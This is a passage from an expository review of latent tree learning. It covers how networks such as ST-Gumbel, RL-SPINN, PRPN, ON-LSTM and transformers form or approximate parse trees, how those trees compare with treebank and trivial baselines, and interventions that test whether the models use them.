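1. The network merges "[MIN" with 4 and then with 7. The vector only has to record that this is a minimum and that the smallest number so far is 4.
2. Merging in the closing bracket turns this partial list into the number 4.
3. The network merges "[MAX" with 2, then with the 4 from the inner list, then with 0. The largest number so far is 4.
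4. The last bracket completes the list, and the answer is 4.

Suppose the network instead merges "[MAX 2" with "[MIN 4" before it reaches the 7. If the new vector records only a maximum of 4, the 7 joins the wrong list and the answer is 7. To avoid this, the vector would have to record that a minimum is still open inside a maximum, along with the partial result of each. A plain LSTM has to do this for every open list, so it has to store more as the nesting gets deeper. With the correct tree, no vector has to hold more than one partial list.

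Some wrong groupings are harmless. In one expression, RL-SPINN first merged three sum operators with each other, which makes little sense, but it still got the right answer because nested sums give the same result as one long sum.

### How the two tree-learning networks did

A Tree-LSTM given the correct trees scored 94.7% with vectors of 48 numbers and 98.7% with vectors of 128. An LSTM with vectors of 1,024 numbers scored 74.4%. The networks in the table all use vectors of 128 numbers, with four runs each.

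| Trees | Average accuracy | Self-F1 | F1 against correct trees, average | F1 against correct trees, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM) | 71.5 | – | – | – |
| RL-SPINN | 60.7 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 71.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 57.6 | 32.3 | 44.5 | 57.3 |
| Random | – | 30.1 | 24.2 | – |
| Always left-branching | – | 100 | 41.6 | – |

Both tree-learning networks did worse than the LSTM, and the trees from separate copies of each network agreed with each other about as little as random trees do. The networks' trees matched the correct ones better than random trees did, but their average scores were close to the 41.6 that a trivial left-branching tree would get.

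RL-SPINN's best run is harder to interpret because its trees had an F1 of 71.1 but its accuracy was only 64.8%. A smaller version with an F1 of 32.1 scored 62.3%, so more than doubling the F1 came with a gain of only 2.5 points. A few misplaced merges may be enough to spoil a long expression, or the merging function may never have learned the arithmetic properly. Nangia and Bowman suspect that the networks kept changing how they built trees, which would make the merging function hard to train, whereas an LSTM always reads in the same order. Training on up to 990,000 examples helped the tree-learning networks less than it helped the LSTM.

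### Better training finds the correct trees

These failures turned out to be a problem of training. Havrylov and colleagues kept ST-Gumbel's way of choosing merges but trained the two halves of the network separately, as described earlier, and averaged 99.2% accuracy over five runs. They needed all of their main changes to reach this. Accuracy fell to 66.5% when they stopped comparing each reward with the network's own best guess, to 64.0% when they removed the limit on how far the tree probabilities could move in one update, and to 64.7% when the two halves shared parameters. Using the popular Adam as the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the learned numbers, lowered the average to 73.0%.

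They inferred from the network's accuracy that it had found the correct trees, without comparing its trees with the correct ones. The inference is reasonable because accuracy dropped only a little on expressions of up to 1,000 symbols, although the longest in training had 130.

*Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compared a network's trees with the correct ones. The network's accuracy was 99.97%, and its trees had an F1 of 100. It reads from left to right and keeps unfinished phrases in a row of memory slots. For each new symbol, attention weights over the slots determine which phrases to complete. The weights can be spread over several slots, so the network may blend several possible merges. To get a single tree, the researchers took the slot with the largest weight at each step. The merging function was as important as the trees, since accuracy fell to 63.1% when the researchers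 replaced it with a simpler one.

ST-Gumbel makes one merge at a time and can't undo an early mistake. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) changed it to keep the five best partial trees at every step. They trained on expressions of up to 100 symbols, with at most five arguments per list, and used the same merging function in all the networks discussed below.

| Trees | Original test set | 900–1,000 symbols | Ten arguments per list |
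|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.95 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Ordered Memory | 99.9 | 76.9 | 84.2 |
| Five best, improved version | 99.9 | 97.2 | 76.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 74.9 | 37.9 | 51.4 |
| Random | 70.6 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Balanced | 59.4 | 35.7 | 45.9 |

ST-Gumbel's learned trees were hardly more useful than random ones, and less useful when lists had ten arguments. Keeping only one candidate failed, but keeping five nearly solved the task.

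### What the correct tree leaves out

The last column shows that a network can have the correct tree and still get the answer wrong. With lists longer than any in training, the network that received the correct trees made mistakes on about a fifth of the expressions, more than Ordered Memory did. To explain those mistakes, one would have to describe how the merging function handles a sixth or seventh argument, and the tree doesn't contain that information.

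Chowdhury and Caragea also warn that the merging function can override the tree by encoding a different structure in its vectors. *Tree-structured composition in neural networks without tree-structured architectures* (2015) gives some support for this. On logical expressions, a plain LSTM fitted 94.8% of the training data, compared with 98.4 to 98.9% for networks that followed the correct trees, though it fell further behind as expressions got longer. The LSTM merges from left to right, so a drawing of its merges would show none of the nesting it had partly learned to handle.

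Good accuracy on easy expressions is weak evidence that a network found the correct tree. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained several networks on a version of ListOps with at most three levels of nesting. A network that always merges along a balanced tree averaged 84.1% on test expressions with the same limits on nesting and list length, compared with 89.9% for the best network and 65.9% for an LSTM. On expressions with five levels of nesting, every network got about half the answers right or fewer.

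It is also a mistake to reject a tree just because it differs from the reference. On a task about the logical relation between two statements, Shen and colleagues found that F1 averaged 84.3 and varied widely between runs, while accuracy stayed much the same. The runs had grouped consecutive operations differently, in ways that didn't affect the result, much as (a or b) or c means the same as a or (b or c). Self-F1 can therefore be low because several trees are equally good. This probably doesn't explain the low self-F1 of the 2018 networks on ListOps, since their accuracy was poor too.

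### Trivial trees on ten language tasks

Solving ListOps has not led to sensible trees for English. After training on MultiNLI, Chowdhury and Caragea's network gave the most weight, 40%, for "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" to a tree that groups "shot an" and "elephant in". Two of the other three trees, with about 20% each, match the sentence's two readings. The network averages the sentence vectors from all of its trees, so no single tree describes the computation.

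In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Haoyue Shi and colleagues tested how much the choice of tree affects accuracy on ordinary text. They trained Tree-LSTMs with five kinds of trees on ten tasks and averaged five runs of each. The table shows results on six of the tasks for networks with a recurrent layer under the tree. The last two rows are BLEU scores and the rest are accuracies.

| Task | Parser | ST-Gumbel | Balanced | Left-branching | Right-branching | No tree (LSTM) |
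|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 92.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| SNLI | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Conjunction linking two sentences | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| Translation into Chinese | 22.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 72.9 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 67.0 |

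Across the ten tasks, balanced trees beat the parser's trees on seven, tied on one and lost on two by 0.2 points. Many of these differences are too small to matter. The gap is clearest in reproducing a sentence from its vector, where right-branching trees beat the parser's by 7.5 points.

Shi and colleagues suggest why each of the two trivial trees succeeded. Right-branching trees put the first words of a sentence closest to the final vector, which helps when a network has to write its output from left to right and an early mistake affects everything after it. Balanced trees are shallow, which Williams and colleagues had also suggested as a reason for ST-Gumbel's accuracy. To test whether shallowness helps, Shi and colleagues generated random trees and varied how often a phrase was split in half rather than into a single word and the rest. On all three tasks they tried, performance generally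 rose as the trees became shallower, even though the trees contained no grammar. Balanced trees also outperformed an LSTM by a larger margin on longer sentences.

To be credited with a network's success, a learned tree should therefore at least beat trivial trees of similar depth, with the same merging function and amount of training. Beating an LSTM isn't enough, because a balanced tree may do that too. ST-Gumbel fails the comparison with trivial trees on most of the ten tasks. As with attention weights, though, a trained network may still depend on a tree that its task doesn't require.

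The correct tree matters a great deal for some tasks, and Shi and colleagues don't conclude that syntax is useless. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) trained networks to transform sentences, using examples that fit both a rule based on word order and a rule based on sentence structure. One such transformation is turning "the dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, which requires moving "will", the verb of the main clause, rather than "can", which comes first. Of the networks that received correct trees, only the one that used them for both reading and writing learned the task and also preferred the structural rule on new sentences. The network that used a tree only for reading preferred the word-order rule.

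### Forcing a network to use a different tree

Shi and colleagues trained a new network for each kind of tree, and Chowdhury and Caragea did the same for ListOps. Neither group ran the more direct test of imposing a different tree on a trained network. ListOps would suit this test well, because the answer a wrong tree would produce is often predictable. If someone forced a network that had solved the task to group "[MAX 2" with "[MIN 4", an answer of 7 would be good evidence that the network relies on its tree, while an answer of 4 would suggest that its vectors contain the correct structure anyway.

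In *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming*, Corro and Titov (2019) instead designed a network that has to use its tree. They changed the ListOps task to counting the arguments of each operation, and used trees that link pairs of symbols. The part that makes the predictions receives the same vector for every symbol, so its predictions can depend only on the links. With the correct links it scored 100%. But the part that chooses the links reads the whole expression first. It could in principle compute the counts and encode them in links unrelated to the real structure, much as a selector can encode a label in the positions of the words it picks.

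The experiments closest to a swap used language models, which build no explicit tree. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) used probes, small networks trained to read a sentence's grammatical structure from a model's internal vectors. In "when the dog scratched the vet", "the vet" can be what the dog scratched or the start of the next clause. The researchers altered the vectors until the probe read the other structure, then ran the rest of the model on the altered vectors. Over a range of middle layers, this shifted the model's predictions for a missing word as the new structure required. It worked with probes that measure how far apart two words are in the tree but not with probes that measure how deep each word is, so a probe can find a structure in the vectors that the model doesn't use.

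*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) reports similar results for GPT-2. Edits to the second layer of the small version made continuations that fitted one of the imposed structures about eight times as likely on average. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of about 20; a factor of eight is 3 bits.) Both experiments support the claim that these models use something like a parse when they predict words. However, the edited vectors may differ from natural ones in other ways, so the change of structure may not be the only cause of the shift in predictions.

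## Trees from models trained to predict words

Predicting the next word may teach a network more about grammar than classifying sentence pairs does. To choose between "is" and "are", for example, a model has to find the verb's subject. In 2017 and 2018, Yikang Shen and others in Montreal built two language models, PRPN and ON-LSTM, whose trees matched a treebank much better than those of ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN. These two models are the best evidence for induced trees, at least as descriptions of language. But each model computes a number for every word as it processes the text, and a separate procedure turns these numbers into a tree, so neither model merges words along the tree.

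### PRPN: distances between neighbouring words

*Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced PRPN, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network. One part of the network uses each word and a few words before it to compute a "syntactic distance" between that word and the one just before it. The distance should be large where a large phrase begins. In "the dog chased cats yesterday", for example, the distances might be 1 at "dog", 4 at "chased", 2 at "cats" and 3 at "yesterday".

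PRPN uses these distances to limit its attention. At each word, it can attend back as far as the nearest earlier word with a larger distance. At "yesterday" it can attend to "cats" and "chased" but not to "the dog", because the distance at "chased" is 4. The limit comes from a gate gᵢ that multiplies the attention weight on each earlier word i:

αⱼ = ½(1 + hardtanh(τ(dₜ − dⱼ))), gᵢ = Πⱼ αⱼ for all j between i and t

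Here dₜ is the distance at the current word, hardtanh limits values to the range −1 to 1, and τ is 10. When two distances are close, the gate lies between 0 and 1, so a small change in the distances changes the prediction. PRPN can therefore learn its distances with ordinary gradients, without the sampling or straight-through estimators that other tree-building networks needed.

To draw a tree, the researchers use the distances again.

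1. They split the sentence before the word with the largest distance, which gives "the dog" and "chased cats yesterday".
2. They separate that word from whatever follows it, which gives "chased" and "cats yesterday".
3. They repeat both steps on the remaining parts until only single words are left.

The result is ((the dog) (chased (cats yesterday))). A linguist would group "chased cats" instead.

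### ON-LSTM: forgetting as a sign of a new phrase

At each word, an ordinary LSTM computes how much of each number in its memory to keep. *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) puts these numbers in a fixed order. Its network, ON-LSTM, has to erase the lower-ranked numbers before it can erase a higher-ranked one. Information that matters for the whole sentence should then be stored in the higher-ranked numbers, which are kept longest. A large erasure should mark the end of a large phrase.

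The gate that does this is a running total of softmax outputs. If the outputs for a memory of four numbers are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the gate is 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, where 0 means erase and 1 means keep. (The LSTM's usual gates then make finer adjustments.) The gate values sum to 2.7, so the amount erased is 4 − 2.7 = 1.3. This amount replaces PRPN's distance, and the same splitting procedure produces the tree.

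### Scores against the treebank

PRPN's trees had an F1 of 70.0 on Wall Street Journal sentences of up to ten words, compared with 61.7 for trees that always branch right. Binary trees could score at most 88.1, because some treebank phrases have more than two parts. But *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2018) found that in the original experiment the model had been trained on the test sentences, though without their trees, and had also been tuned on them.

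They reran the original code five times with separate training and test sentences, and the result held up. The version of PRPN tuned for predicting words averaged 70.5, unexpectedly better than the version tuned for parsing. They also trained PRPN on the sentences from SNLI and MultiNLI without the labels. On MultiNLI, its trees had a median F1 of 46 to 49 against a parser's trees, while ST-Gumbel's had 24 and random trees 27. The designs differ in other ways, but this suggests that word prediction teaches more grammar than the sentence-pair labels do.

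The table gives average F1 for models trained on the Wall Street Journal, together with the trivial trees as the ON-LSTM paper scored them.

| Trees | Up to ten words | Test set, all lengths |
|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 70.5 | 37.4 |
| ON-LSTM, first layer | 35.2 | 20.0 |
| ON-LSTM, second layer | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| ON-LSTM, third layer | 54.0 | 36.6 |
| Random | 31.7 | 18.4 |
| Balanced | 43.4 | 24.5 |
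| Right-branching | 56.6 | 39.8 |

On sentences of all lengths, PRPN does slightly worse than always branching right. Htut and colleagues did not see this because their paper gives the right-branching score as 16.5 instead of 39.8. Both papers give the same PRPN scores, so only the baseline changed, probably because of punctuation. If the final full stop counts as a word, every phrase in a right-branching tree includes it, whereas the treebank attaches it to the whole sentence, so almost no phrases match. Against the higher baseline, PRPN succeeds only on short sentences, except for some runs trained on the sentence-pair text, the best of which reached 42.8. ON-LSTM's second layer beats the baseline by about 8 points on both sets.

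### Five restarts of ON-LSTM

Zhang (2020), in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, trained ON-LSTM from five random starts to see how consistent its trees were. The second layer's trees averaged an F1 of 46.4 against the treebank and had a self-F1 of 65.7, compared with 24.8 for random trees. That gap is 41 points, while ST-Gumbel's was 17, although the two studies used different sentences. Zhang built the random trees with the same splitting procedure but put the split points in random order, so the procedure alone can't explain the agreement.

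The copies also made the same mistakes. In the clause "before prices stabilize", the treebank keeps the three words together, but ON-LSTM's highest split falls just before "stabilize". Zhang checked 30 subordinate clauses and found that the five copies put the highest split before the main verb in 67 to 90% of them, which the treebank never does. Zhang attributes this to the model reading from left to right. When it reaches "before", the words so far don't show whether a clause will follow, as in "before prices stabilize", or only a short phrase, as in "before noon". A verb is a much more reliable sign that a large phrase has begun.

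This tendency also raises the model's score. The model found 55.5% of verb phrases, compared with 12.5% for random trees, but only 20.8% of subordinate clauses, compared with 10.2%. Zhang found no pattern in how it split complex noun phrases such as "the white shirt and blue jeans".

Some of the agreement between copies may come from the design they share. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) compared several parsers trained without trees and found that parsers of different designs agreed with each other less than reruns of one design did. A high self-F1 is therefore better evidence that a design produces similar trees each time it is trained than that the data alone would lead any model to the same grammar.

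### A bias in the splitting procedure

Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, objected that the splitting procedure itself favours trees that suit English. In "the dog chased cats yesterday", the distance is larger at "yesterday" than at "cats", which suggests the tree ((the dog) ((chased cats) yesterday)). But the procedure can't build that tree, because after it splits the sentence before "chased", the distance at that word is still the largest in its part, so the procedure has to split it off next. This kind of restriction excludes only one of the 14 possible trees for five words, but 2,535 of the 4,862 for ten words.

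The trees the procedure can build lean to the right. Given random numbers, it is twice as likely to group the last three words of a sentence into a phrase as the first three. Dyer and colleagues then applied it to an ordinary LSTM, using the sum of its forget gates at each word. The F1 on the full test set was 47.0, almost the same as ON-LSTM's 47.7, so the ordered memory had hardly improved the trees. When they used a mirror-image procedure that leans to the left, the score fell to 33.8.

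This drop of 13 points probably overstates the bias. With random numbers, the two procedures score 19.9 and 16.8, only 3 points apart. The mirrored procedure also splits after the word with the largest number instead of before it. If heavy forgetting at a word means that a phrase ended just before that word, the mirrored split is in the wrong place. Even so, its score of 33.8 with the forget gates is twice its score with random numbers, so the gates do contain information about phrases. The bias is a bigger problem for the comparison with the right-branching baseline, where the lead is only 8 points.

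Dyer and colleagues suggest scoring either whole phrases or the gaps between words, because both methods would make every tree possible. They saw no obvious way to get such scores from an ordinary LSTM. But PRPN's distances could serve as gap scores, since each describes a pair of neighbouring words.

### Whether the models use these trees

A match with a treebank is evidence that a tree is plausible, but not that it is faithful. ON-LSTM gives three different trees for each sentence, one per layer, and all three layers contribute to the prediction. Researchers report the second layer's tree because it matches the treebank best, rather than for how much the prediction depends on it.

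PRPN has a stronger claim because its distances control its attention. When Shen, Lin and colleagues trained a version with ordinary attention instead, its perplexity rose from 62.0 to 64.4, so the distances help a little. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) But this compares two separately trained networks, and it tests the distances, not the tree that people draw from them. PRPN must also predict each word before seeing it, so it uses an estimate of the next word's distance, while the tree uses the distance computed afterwards. As with ST-Gumbel, a more direct test would impose a different tree on the trained network, here by changing its distances.

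ON-LSTM's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that it relies on a good tree. A model that did should match a verb to its noun even when a clause separates them, as in "the dogs that the man likes bark". On such sentences, a version of ON-LSTM trained on Wikipedia chose the correct verb form 57% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary LSTM and 50% for guessing. When no clause separated the noun and verb, the ordinary LSTM was slightly better.

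### Trees fitted to a transformer's computation

Transformers have no part that builds a tree, but their computation might still resemble one. In a network that merges words along a tree, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, looked for phrases with this property. For each run of neighbouring words p in a sentence S, they computed

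SCI(S, p) = d(v, ṽ)

where v combines the vectors of the words in p when the transformer reads the whole sentence, and ṽ does the same when they block attention to words outside p. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine between the two vectors. A small SCI (span contextual invariance) means that the surrounding words hardly affect the phrase. The tree projection is the tree whose phrases have the smallest total SCI.

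A tree for "red apples fell" can group either "red apples" or "apples fell". If the distances for these phrases are 0.1 and 0.5, the projection groups "red apples". Murty and colleagues measure how tree-like the computation is by subtracting the best tree's total from the average over all trees, which here gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. They compare with the average because a transformer that ignored context entirely would have a distance of 0 for every phrase, so every tree would have the same total.

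They also prove that the total SCI is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the transformer's phrase vectors. A small total therefore guarantees that a good imitation exists, though one may also exist when the total is large.

This method scores whole phrases, as Dyer and colleagues had recommended, and takes the tree from the model's own computation. But treebanks still have some influence, because Murty and colleagues usually chose to start the blocking at the layer that gave the best match with the reference trees.

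Small transformers were trained on three tasks: translating artificial English sentences into logical formulas (COGS), carrying out nested operations on lists, and turning questions about US geography into database queries. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training. On the first two tasks, the encoders' trees also moved closer to the reference trees.

To check that the trees described something real in the model, Murty and colleagues added noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's final vector changed. In six of the eight encoders, the noise had a larger effect when both words were in the same phrase of the projected tree than when they were equally far apart but in different phrases. With random trees, sharing a phrase made little difference. This is better evidence than a treebank score because it concerns the model's own behaviour, though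 it shows an effect only on internal vectors, not on the model's answer.

Tree-likeness was also correlated with better generalisation. Murty and colleagues trained five copies of a four-layer encoder on COGS and on the geography questions, and saved each copy at many points in training. A saved model's tree-likeness predicted its accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts better than its accuracy on ordinary test examples did. They suggest choosing the most tree-like model when several are equally accurate. But tree-likeness and generalisation both tend to rise during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

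The answers to these three tasks depend heavily on structure. When Murty and colleagues trained the encoders only to fill in missing words, none of the trees became more like the reference trees. They used little training data, so the result may not apply to large language models, but it is a reason not to assume that word prediction always leads to tree-like computation.

### Testing phrase structure in large language models

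Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, tested large models through their behaviour. They told people and ChatGPT that John says "she had" for "She had an idea", and asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The instructions didn't mention phrases, but people and ChatGPT both tended to remove a complete phrase, such as "some orders". In one set of English sentences, people did so 93% of the time and ChatGPT 87%. On the Chinese versions, ChatGPT did so only 43% of the time, still above chance. An LSTM trained on this task alone needed about 50 examples to reach similar rates in the main English experiment.

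Phrases therefore influence what the model does, but a behavioural test can't identify the internal structure responsible, so researchers also edit the model's vectors. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses such edits on sentences in which a word is separated from the place where it is understood, as "what" is in "what the dog chased". It reports that language models use shared structure to handle different constructions of this kind. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies interventions across languages and includes random labels among its controls. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compares altering four attention heads that link verbs to their subjects with altering four random heads.

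The most detailed edits come from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Adding up word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. McCoy and colleagues proposed that models avoid this by combining each word with a role, such as subject or object, before adding:

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word, rᵢ is a vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b map the result to the model's vectors. They fitted this formula to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it did arithmetic, logic, coding and three grammatical tasks, such as turning sentences into the passive. They then replaced the model's vectors for the input with the formula's approximations in every layer. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy fell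 by at most 2.4 points on any task.

The formula also predicts how to edit a sentence inside the model. For the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting the term for "polite" as an adjective of the object and adding the term for "polite" as an adjective of the subject made GPT-OSS respond as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective in this way worked in 98% of cases, a prepositional phrase in 89%, and a relative clause in 96%. Moving a relative clause sometimes required a verb inside it to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change. The average success rate for the 31 kinds of edit across all the tasks was 90%.

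Word order alone doesn't explain these results, because edits that followed word order but ignored the sentence's structure mostly failed. Changing a word's role worked much less well when McCoy and colleagues edited only that word's vectors, so the information about structure seems to be spread over the vectors of later words too.

In another experiment, on seven language models, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the single vector at its final full stop. When the sentences varied in grammar, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends, described these vectors much better than grammatical roles did. This doesn't contradict the GPT-OSS result, because the separate network only had to repeat the words in order, and the experiment didn't test whether the language models used the vector.

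The edits to GPT-OSS are strong evidence that it relies on grammatical structure when someone asks it to manipulate grammar. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar and the prompts included worked examples, so the model may rely on this structure less when it continues ordinary text. The edits also don't show that it builds a tree. A list of labelled positions such as "adjective of the subject" would be enough to explain many of them, and such a list doesn't include which words the model combined first.
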